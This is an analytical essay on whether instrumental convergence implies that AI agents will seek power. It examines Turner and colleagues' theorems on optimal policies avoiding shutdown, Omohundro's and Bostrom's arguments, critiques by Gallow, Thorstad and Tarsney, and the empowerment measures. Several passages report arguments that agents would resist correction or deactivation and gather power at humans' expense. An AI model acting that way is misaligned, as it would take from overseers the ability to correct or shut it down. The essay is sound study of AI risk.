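# Does a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown imply that AI agents will pursue power?

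## The question and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a person who wants to travel and a person who wants to buy a house both have a reason to want money. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have applied this idea to artificial agents, meaning AI systems that act on the world to bring about some outcome. Whatever its final goal, such an agent will probably do better if it stays switched on, keeps its options open and has resources. Many of these researchers conclude that capable AI agents will tend to pursue power, and that people may be unable to stop them.

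For years the case that AI agents would seek power was mostly informal. Then Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in a class of simple mathematical models, under stated conditions, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep a range of options available. In many of these models that means avoiding shutdown. In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) argued that most goals an agent might have conflict with human ones, and so, on his reading of the theorems, a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction". That is a large step from a count of possible goals to a forecast of how a machine would behave after deployment. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, wrote that the earlier results do "not immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power",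 and tried to supply part of the missing argument.

### A robot at a fork

Turner and colleagues state their results in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn numerical rewards. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that, at each moment, observes the state of its environment and the reward it has received, then acts. It aims to maximise its total reward, with later rewards discounted.

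A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch ends at a cupboard where the robot switches off for good. The right branch leads to a hall, from which the robot can go to a workshop or a garden. It can then move between the two, or stay in one, indefinitely. The model's five states are Fork, Off, Hall, Workshop and Garden. Going left and going right are actions. A policy specifies what the robot does in each state, for instance "right at Fork, on into Workshop, then stay". The models represent shutdown as a terminal state, here Off, which the robot cannot leave whatever action it takes. This is a Markov decision process because the next state depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes chance, not on how the robot reached the current state.

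A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in these models it stands for the agent's goal. Say that Workshop has reward 1, Off has 0.5 and the other states have 0. The discount rate, written $\gamma$, is the number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If a policy takes the robot through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, its value is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

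and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left earns 0.5 at every step from the first onward, which adds up to $0.5 \times 0.9/(1-0.9) = 4.5$. Going right and settling in Workshop earns 1 at every step from the second onward, or $0.81/0.1 = 8.1$. The optimal policy goes right. Lower $\gamma$ to 0.4, and the totals become about 0.33 for left and 0.27 for right: the workshop pays better but one step later, and for this robot the delay outweighs the gain. The changeover falls at $\gamma = 0.5$.

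If the two rewards are swapped, so that Off has 1 and Workshop has 0.5, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ going left is worth 9 and going right 4.05, and the optimal policy is to switch off. The shutdown state carries a reward like any other state, and a goal can favour it, which is why the theorems concern most reward functions, not all. Shutdown avoidance here means choosing an action other than the one that leads to shutdown, for whatever reason. A robot that goes right to reach the workshop avoids shutdown in this sense, even if it has no concept of being off and no fear of it.

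In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent receives the terminal state's reward again at every later step, as in the sums above. Krakovna and Kramar count that reward only once. Under their convention, the robot with a reward of 1 for Off gets 0.9 by going left and still gets 4.05 by going right, so the goal that favoured shutdown now favours staying on.

A reward function also may not be a good stand-in for a trained system's goals. Developers use reward as a training signal, and Krakovna and Kramar point out that the agent may not learn to optimise it. They assume that the agent learns some reward function during training, which may differ from the one the developers used.

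### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The idea is older than the theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in a short lecture in 2008, using the harmless-sounding example of a chess-playing robot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a robot can't play chess once someone turns it off. Any action that lets this happen therefore scores very low by the robot's own standard, so the robot "will act strongly to try and prevent that". He made a similar case for acquiring space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. In the paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

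Years later, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shortened the argument further. If your goal is to play good chess and you cannot play while turned off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This version is about what a chess player *should* do given that one goal, whereas the lecture is about what the robot *will* do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence, discussed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) alongside his orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence. If instrumental convergence also holds, we could still guess at its intermediate aims. Bostrom discussed five: survival,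 keeping its final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

Power is not on the list. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's work, and that later researchers identified power as a candidate. Many of the older items can be explained in terms of power. Staying alive, for instance, is useful because a dead agent has no power to pursue anything.

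Bostrom was more guarded than Omohundro. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file them. He tied the case for survival to goals that extend some way into the future, and a high discount rate at the fork similarly reduces the weight the agent gives to the future. He also allowed that software able to copy itself might have little reason to keep any particular copy running.

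### Useful to have, likely to pursue

In his official statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in most circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by a large number of intelligent agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad splits this statement at the word "implying" into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue them.

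Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same distinction in different terms. He calls the claim about usefulness the convergent instrumental value thesis and keeps "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim about pursuit, which he states in terms of what it would be rational for an agent to pursue. (For an ideally rational agent, this is the same as what it would pursue.) He also argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the pursuit requires, how risky it is and what else the agent could be doing, and none of these can be inferred from how valuable the thing would be to have.

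Gallow thinks the common phrase "will be incentivised" helps people overlook the difference between two claims. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean that it would benefit from having them, or that it would be rational for it to seek them. The claim about benefit is easier to defend, but predicting behaviour requires the claim about seeking.

One reply is that a superintelligent machine could easily get wealth, technology and the rest, so the drawbacks that deter Gallow would not deter it. Bostrom relies on a similar idea. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that it really had made 32. Bostrom says explicitly that it would do so only as long as checking had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do. He also grants that agents without easy ways to expand, or with rivals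 of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources.

Gallow's objection to the reply is that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that without empirical evidence. The objection seems right about costs, but it is weaker against the other half of the billionaire example, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail at what it tries, whatever it wants.

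Thorstad adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

Even Goal Realization is disputed. Gallow finds it plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, but the philosopher Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for something to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the alarming conclusions.

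### The steps from usefulness to harm

The argument from "most goals favour staying on" to "AI agents will pursue power at our expense" has several steps, and the evidence can be much stronger for one step than for the next.

1. Having the thing would help the agent with its goal. This is Goal Realization.
2. Most possible goals favour going after it. This asks for more than usefulness, because an action is optimal only if it beats the alternatives after costs. The results of Turner and colleagues on optimal policies belong here.
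3. The goals that training is likely to produce favour it too. Developers do not pick an agent's goals at random from everything possible; as Krakovna and Kramar note, training shapes them.
4. The agent actually pursues it. A trained agent need not be even approximately optimal, a difficulty that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli take up in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.
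5. The agent pursues it at the expense of people. An agent can keep its own options open without taking any away from others. Thorstad calls the extreme case, in which success would permanently disempower humanity, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Tarsney defends a version of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he says that an argument for catastrophe needs further premises. One is that it is hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. Another is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power instrumentally would endanger humanity. He does not try to defend the whole argument and is unsure how much weight to give it.

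### What "power as a goal" can mean

The word "pursue" is also ambiguous, since people who say that an AI has power as a goal may mean any of three things.

- A tendency in behaviour: the agent's actions tend to leave it with more power than the alternatives would, whatever it is that produces those actions.
- An instrumental goal: the agent plans for power, choosing actions because they bring power and because power will help with something else.
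- A final goal: the agent values power for its own sake, and would want it even if it served no further purpose.

Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking when it puts the agent in a position of greater power, so the label depends on where the action leads and not on what happens inside the agent. The robot that turns right at the fork will usually count as seeking power compared with one that turns left, because it has more options from Hall than from Off. Yet the robot might contain only a table listing one action for each state. Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind agents that plan, working out what would serve their goals and acting on it. Neither needed to assume that such an agent values power for its own sake, and Bostrom said explicitly that it might place no final value even on its own survival.

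## Different meanings of "power"

The word "power" has at least five meanings that matter here, and an argument about AI can go wrong by starting with one and ending with another.

### Five notions

The narrowest meaning of "power" is the ability to achieve the goals one actually has. If the robot at the fork wants only to be off and has just gone left, it gets everything it wants from then on. But it could not achieve any other goal from there, so it lacks what Turner and colleagues mean by power, which is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They illustrate this with the saying that money is power, since money helps with many goals, and with a person under physical restraint, who can pursue very few. A rich and healthy woman whose one remaining wish is to talk to her dead brother has this broad ability but cannot achieve the goal she actually has.

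A third notion is the number of options available. A prisoner who may borrow any of ten thousand library books has many options but still can't do most of the things a person might want to do. A fourth notion is control of general-purpose resources, such as money, energy or computing power. How useful these are depends on the setting. A castaway's suitcase of banknotes would help with almost any goal in a city, but with very few on the island.

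"Power" can also mean power over people, which is the ability to decide outcomes against their will or to take away their ability to decide. A badly paid prison guard has this power over prisoners, even though he may have little money and few prospects. A mining robot alone on an asteroid could have plenty of energy and machinery, and a huge range of things it could build, but it would have no power over people because nobody else is there.

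The things meant by "power" tend to go together in ordinary life, so they are easy to confuse. Tarsney points out that power can mean the ability to bring about the outcomes you desire, or the ability to bring about outcomes whether or not you desire them. Only the second meaning helps to predict the behaviour of an agent whose final goals are unknown, because under the first we would need to know its goals before we could say which of its options gave it more power.

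### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues turn the ability to achieve a wide range of goals into a number, which they write in capitals. In their models, the value of an optimal policy measures how well the agent can do by one reward function. They average this over many reward functions and make two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

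Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from $s$ under the reward function $R$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The agent uses the best policy for each reward function, and the resulting values are then averaged. A state therefore scores well if an agent starting there can do well on average across these reward functions.

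The first correction subtracts $R(s)$, the reward of the current state. The agent receives this reward whatever it does next, so the reward does not measure its control over the future.

The second is the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. A reward of $r$ at every step from the next one onward adds up to $r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Going left at the fork, with a reward of 0.5 for Off, was worth 4.5 at a discount rate of 0.9. At 0.99 it would be worth 49.5, even though the robot would have no more control over anything. Multiplying by the factor turns both totals into 0.5, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step, counted from the next step on.

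Now let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. From Off, the robot has no choice: it receives Off's reward for ever. One draw averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From Workshop, the robot can stay or move to Garden and settle there, so it gets the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below $x$ only if both are, which has probability $x^2$, and the average is therefore

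$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Hall also scores 2/3, since from there the robot can go straight to the better of the two places. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

The off state has a POWER of 1/2 rather than zero, because an agent with no control still gets 1/2 on average. The gain from each extra choice also shrinks quickly. With $n$ places to settle in and a discount rate near 1, POWER is close to $n/(n+1)$, so going from one place to two adds 1/6, while going from nine to ten adds less than 1/100.

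POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches. Suppose the robot could visit the garden but had to return to the workshop on the next step. Turner and colleagues work out a case with this structure, and their result gives Workshop a POWER of $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$. At a discount rate near 1, that is about 0.58, which is between the score for Off and the score for a robot that can settle in either place.

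All these values depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ always gives Off a reward of 1 and every other state 0, then Off has the highest POWER possible. So a claim that one state has more POWER than another has to be either about a particular distribution or about most distributions. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about most distributions.

The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. As Turner and colleagues remark, some policy would have you pick a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent that can go left, where it can easily find two final states, or right, where there are three, but two of those three can each be reached only by a single action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. POWER tends to be higher on the right. An agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly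 never find those two actions, so it would be better off going left.

Their remedy is a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. With uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, the starting point scores 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows about everything except the two hidden states, and 5/6 for one that knows everything. On this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning. Similarly, the measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) counts, roughly, how many goals a person can choose to reach given their information, their cognitive abilities and what others do.

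### Empowerment

An older measure is closer to a count of options. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to measure this kind of preparedness without reference to any task. In information theory terms, it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into its sensor readings a given number of steps later. If nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. For a robot that looks one step ahead and can tell the rooms apart, empowerment is 0 bits in Off and 1 bit in Hall.

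Like POWER, empowerment concerns what the agent could do. Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but doesn't jump, because the fall would leave it with less influence.

Turner and colleagues argue that their measure, POWER, does better than empowerment in several cases. Empowerment requires someone to choose a number of steps, whereas POWER uses the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as that number grows.

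They also compare two environments in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. The agent can choose the two states independently in only one of these environments. At any given moment it can reach the same number of states in both environments, so its empowerment is the same. But if one intermediate state and one later state carry rewards, the agent may be able to collect both only in the environment with independent choices. That environment gives the agent more POWER when rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution. The garden that the robot can visit but not stay in is a similar case. The robot can be in either of two places at every horizon, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but its POWER is lower than if it could stay in either place.

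Turner and colleagues grant that empowerment could be adjusted to cover whole sequences of states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use such a version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* and still find a wide gap between influence and the ability to achieve goals. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work.

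The robot can enable a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives $8^3=512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot reach any goal. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals with certainty. This gives only 13 possible histories (one of four goals at one of three moments, or none at all), or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore enable the switches.

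Averaging over goals doesn't necessarily solve this. If every setting of the seven switches counted as a state with its own randomly drawn reward, the person could settle in any of 128 states, and given enough time the switchboard would have a POWER of about 0.99, compared with about 0.83 for the useful controls. POWER avoids the mistake only if the distribution gives little weight to goals about switch settings. The "wide range of goals" has to be one that someone has reason to care about or expect.

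The disagreement also appears in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states in each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by a score derived from the measure of goal attainment in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The two measures are clearly related, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

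### Gallow's dilemma

Gallow thinks that defining power is a problem for the claim that power is useful whatever your goals. If power means the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without giving anything up, the claim is true by definition. In the same sense, he says, it would be useful to have birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena, if you gave up nothing to get them, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will pursue these things. This kind of power also takes different forms for different ends, so we wouldn't know what to look for in an agent whose ends we didn't know.

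If power means having more options, the claim is no longer trivial, but it may be false. Choosing takes effort, and it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. People may also resent someone who has more options than they do, and the resulting competition can damage relationships.

The mathematics of POWER leaves out the effort of deliberation. It assumes that the agent finds its best policy effortlessly, so an extra option can never hurt, because the agent can ignore it. The model can represent other people's resentment only through its effects, for instance if they close off states that the agent could otherwise have reached. The theorems therefore still hold, but Gallow's point limits where they apply. The effort of deliberation may matter less for a fast machine than for a person, but the reaction of others may well matter more, since people who distrust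 a machine may try to switch it off.

POWER is also not trivial in the way the first definition is, because an optimal agent does not always go where POWER is highest. Turner gives an example in the blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third and still lets you go to college afterwards, so it keeps all three careers open and gives you more power. But if each career is equally likely to be best for you, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three. In the version Turner and colleagues calculate, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

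Tarsney has a different reply to the charge of triviality. He defines power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and gives four precise versions of this definition. Some of his results are elementary, but he argues that they are still informative about behaviour. If one position improves on another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept at least a small risk to reach it. He acknowledges that real choices seldom look like this, since most close off some possibilities while opening others.

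To keep the argument about AI from being trivial, a definition of power must let us recognise power without knowing the agent's particular goals. It must also leave open whether getting power is worth what the agent gives up for it. POWER meets both conditions reasonably well, given a sensible distribution over goals. To avoid equivocation, the thing that most goals favour must also be the thing that would harm people if an AI had it. Otherwise, the argument needs a further premise to connect the two.

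POWER on its own does not meet that last condition. Thorstad observes that having more of it only makes an agent better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Concluding that the agent would seek power over people requires further premises about its situation, for example that humans control what it needs or could stop it from achieving its goals, and that its gain would be their loss.

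## Why most reward functions favour open options and survival

At the fork, some reward functions make it optimal for the robot to switch off, and others make it optimal to go on to the hall. There are infinitely many of each, so we can't tell by counting which kind is more common. Turner and colleagues pair them up instead. They show that, under certain conditions, every reward function that favours the branch with fewer options has a rearranged version that favours the branch with more. These conditions are much stricter for an agent that discounts the future than for one that cares only about its long-run average reward.

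### Describing options without rewards

The proofs need a way to describe what an agent can do before anyone says what it wants. For this, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution is a list with one entry per state, giving the total discounted time that the agent spends there:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\big]$$

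Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. At a discount rate of 0.9, going left at the fork gives 1 for Fork and 9 for Off. Going right and settling in Workshop gives 1 for Fork, 0.9 for Hall and 8.1 for Workshop. The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so the policy determines how a fixed total of discounted time is divided among the states. The value of a policy is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward.

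From Off, the robot has only one visit distribution. From Workshop it has three, because it can stay, move to Garden and stay there, or go back and forth forever. Going back and forth is never strictly best, because the robot does better to settle in the place with the higher reward, and does equally well settling in either if the rewards are equal. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and they can often ignore it in their results.

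One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if relabelling the states turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger one. The relabelling can only swap states in pairs or leave them unchanged. For example, swapping the labels Off and Workshop turns "in Off for ever" into "in Workshop for ever", which the robot can do from Workshop, so the options at Workshop contain a copy of the options at Off. Having more options is not enough, because the same relabelling must turn each option in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

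### Orbits and what "most" means

We can swap rewards between states in the same way. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. If one of five states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has five members, one for each place the 1 could go. If all five rewards differ, the orbit has 120 members.

In the orbit with a single 1, at a discount rate of 0.9, the robot should go left if the 1 is on Off, and right if it is on Hall, Workshop or Garden. If the 1 is on Fork, the choice makes no difference. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which going right wins three to one with one abstention. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if it does not lose such a vote in any orbit. They extend the definition to probability distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is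 the case where that function has probability 1, so the results do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

This standard is demanding because it must hold in every orbit, including those with unusual rewards, such as very small or negative ones. But it allows ties, so "most" guarantees only that, for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit, the claim holds or the two sides are equal. Turner and colleagues therefore add a further condition to each result, under which the opposite claim is false and, in at least one orbit, more reward functions must favour the larger set of options than the smaller one. The standard also gives every reward function in an orbit equal weight, and whether that is a sensible way to predict what a real agent will want is a separate question.

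### More options at every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares states by their POWER, the average over goals that was defined earlier. If the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. For example, Workshop has at least as much POWER as Off for most of these distributions. The result only compares two states at a time. State A may have more POWER than B for most distributions, and B may have more than C for most distributions, but they need not be the same distributions.

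Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose the options that remain after action $a$ contain a copy of those that remain after action $a'$. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition:

- If the agent can never return to its current state after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions with bounded rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at its current state, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions.

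The robot's fork does not meet the main requirement. Going left takes the robot straight to a state where it stays forever. No option on the right matches this, because the robot has to pass through the hall and cannot stop there.

Suppose the five rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.55 and 0, and the discount rate is 0.5. Of the 120 ways to assign them, 70 make it optimal to switch off and only 50 make it optimal to go right. Going right is worth the average of the hall's reward and the better room's reward, so switching off can be optimal even when the better room has the highest reward. For example, if Off has 0.95, Hall has 0.8 and the better room has 1, going right is worth only 0.9, so switching off is optimal.

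If the robot is now allowed to stay in the hall, "one step at Fork, then Hall for ever" becomes possible. Swapping Off and Hall turns "one step at Fork, then Off for ever" into this new option, so Proposition 6.9 applies.

In this case, the proof works by swapping two rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, Off must have a higher reward than Hall, since otherwise the robot could do at least as well by going right and stopping in the hall. Swapping these two rewards makes going right strictly better, because stopping in the hall now earns what Off used to earn, and Off earns only what the hall used to earn. Swapping again restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions that favour left can't become the same one after the swap. Each orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour right as favour left. With the same five rewards as before,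 the count is now 60 to 60.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these two propositions have symmetry requirements that are hard to meet. The requirements are easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which they treat as a discount rate of exactly 1. Rewards on the way to the agent's final destination don't affect that average, so the hall cannot break the symmetry.

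In this case, recurrent state distributions replace visit distributions. They give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. From Fork, the robot can spend all its time in Off, Workshop or Garden, or divide it equally between Workshop and Garden. Fork and Hall no longer appear. Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of the result about states. If the long-run outcomes available from one state contain a copy of the undominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions.

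Theorem 6.13 is the main result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from its current state. Suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and that no outcome in either set shares a state with any undominated outcome outside them. Then for most distributions, an average-optimal policy (one that earns the highest possible average reward) is at least as likely to lead to $D$ as to $D'$. The condition on shared states ensures that swapping rewards between $D$ and $D'$ does not change the value of the agent's other alternatives.

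Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If the agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay for ever, then for most distributions, ending up outside any given one of them is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in it. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

The corollary applies to the workshop as well as the off state, so most reward functions also lead the robot to end up somewhere other than the workshop. But the robot can still pass through the workshop on its way to the garden. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a robot in the middle of a room, which will tend not to stay on that exact spot for ever but may well walk across it. The robot cannot pass through Off, because it can never leave. A policy that ends up elsewhere must therefore avoid shutdown entirely, which is how the corollary yields the paper's conclusion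 about survival.

The argument extends only partly from average-reward agents to agents that discount the future very slightly. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at a discount rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for the probability that an action is optimal to future work.

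### How often shutdown is best

Suppose that the hall leads to $n$ rooms instead of two, that the robot must choose one and stay there permanently, and that it cannot stop in the hall. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. An average-reward robot should go wherever the reward is highest among the $n$ rooms and Off. Each of these $n+1$ states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

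$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With two rooms, that is one chance in three, and with 99 rooms, one in a hundred.

The same limit holds within every orbit, even if rewards are not random. If a reward function makes Off strictly best, swapping Off's reward with that of any one of the $n$ rooms gives a new reward function that makes that room strictly best. No two combinations of starting function and room give the same new function, so at most $1/(n+1)$ of any orbit makes shutdown strictly best. The 2021 theorems guarantee only a limit of one half, and Turner and colleagues ask in their discussion whether having many such swaps would imply a stronger tendency.

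Discounting weakens the effect. Let rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. Going right is then worth as much as a reward of $(1-\gamma)R(\text{Hall})+\gamma R(\text{best room})$ at every step from the next one on, which the robot compares with the reward of Off. The chance that a uniform draw falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. So the chance that going right is better equals the average of this mixture, and shutdown is best with probability

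$$1-\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma n}{n+1}\right).$$

| Permanent rooms | Discount rate 0.5 | Discount rate 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| 9 | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 99 | 26% | 6% | 1% |

At a discount rate of 0.5, the chance never falls below 25%, no matter how many rooms there are. This is because the robot has to go through the hall to reach any room, and a low enough reward in the hall can outweigh the reward from the best room.

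The probabilities also depend on how the model divides the world into states. If it has $m$ off states and $n$ rooms, an off state is best for an average-reward robot with probability $m/(m+n)$. With nine off states and one room, nine goals in ten favour shutdown. Choosing to model shutdown as a single state and life outside it as thousands of states therefore determines much of the result.

This fork also shows how little "seeking power" can involve. Going right counts as seeking power when the robot is very far-sighted, but each permanent room has no more POWER than Off. The robot gives up its extra POWER one step later by entering one of these rooms, which is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe survival as power-seeking relative to dying, so avoiding shutdown is enough to count as seeking power here, even though the robot does not go on to accumulate anything.

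### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player moves through a maze while ghosts try to catch him. They keep the game's rules but discard its scoring, so a reward function can assign any number to each state. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final position of everything in the maze.

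In the paper's example, a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Moving left leads only to one game-over state, while moving in other directions lets the player reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. By Corollary 6.14, not moving left is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

This result is weaker than it may sound. For most reward functions the player shouldn't die here and now, but many of them may still favour dying somewhere else later. The game-over state shows the final position, so dying in another part of the maze is a different terminal state, and it is one of the options the player keeps by not moving left. A reward function that gives the most reward for ending the game in the top right-hand corner therefore also favours avoiding this ghost. Turner also noted the dependence on far-sightedness in *Clarifying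 Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he restricted his claims about staying alive in *Pac-Man* and prolonging a game of tic-tac-toe to the limit in which the discount rate approaches 1.

Timing matters in a similar way in the paper's example of a robot in a room with a vase. An earlier version suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. One commenter objected that plenty of reward functions are indifferent to the vase, and that for every one that favours an intact vase there is another that favours a broken one. The final version says that optimal policies tend to avoid *immediately* breaking the vase. This claim is easier to defend because a robot that leaves the vase alone can still break it later. For the same reason, the claim doesn't imply that the vase will survive.

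### From the model to a real off switch

Turner and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which people try to deactivate a misbehaving agent. They write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that a machine smarter than any human would have prepared for attempts to deactivate it.

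The theorems apply only to an agent that follows an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states and always knows which state it is in. A robot that sees through a camera doesn't know the full state of its environment, and neither does a chatbot that sees only what a user has typed. Turner and Tadepalli later acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable, and Turner and colleagues gave a similar warning in the 2021 paper. They expected the key conclusions to generalise, but cautioned that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Their further suggestion that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

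The phrase "if physically possible" also matters, because the theorems can predict that an agent will stop people from switching it off only if some course of action in the environment would stop them. If the operators will switch the robot off whatever it does, every policy ends in Off, and in the long run no reward function favours one policy over another.

### When gaining power is a detour

In 2019, Turner gave up on a simpler and more general theorem, that optimal agents tend to head for whichever state gives them the most power. He did so after the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how he had interpreted an earlier result. His counterexample was the choice between college and trade school described earlier, in which the option that gives more power is usually a detour. He said that it "kills any hope" of such a theorem.

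Appendix B of the 2021 paper has a proof that uses an environment of the same kind. The conflict arises because POWER measures how much the agent can get on average, whereas the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is best.

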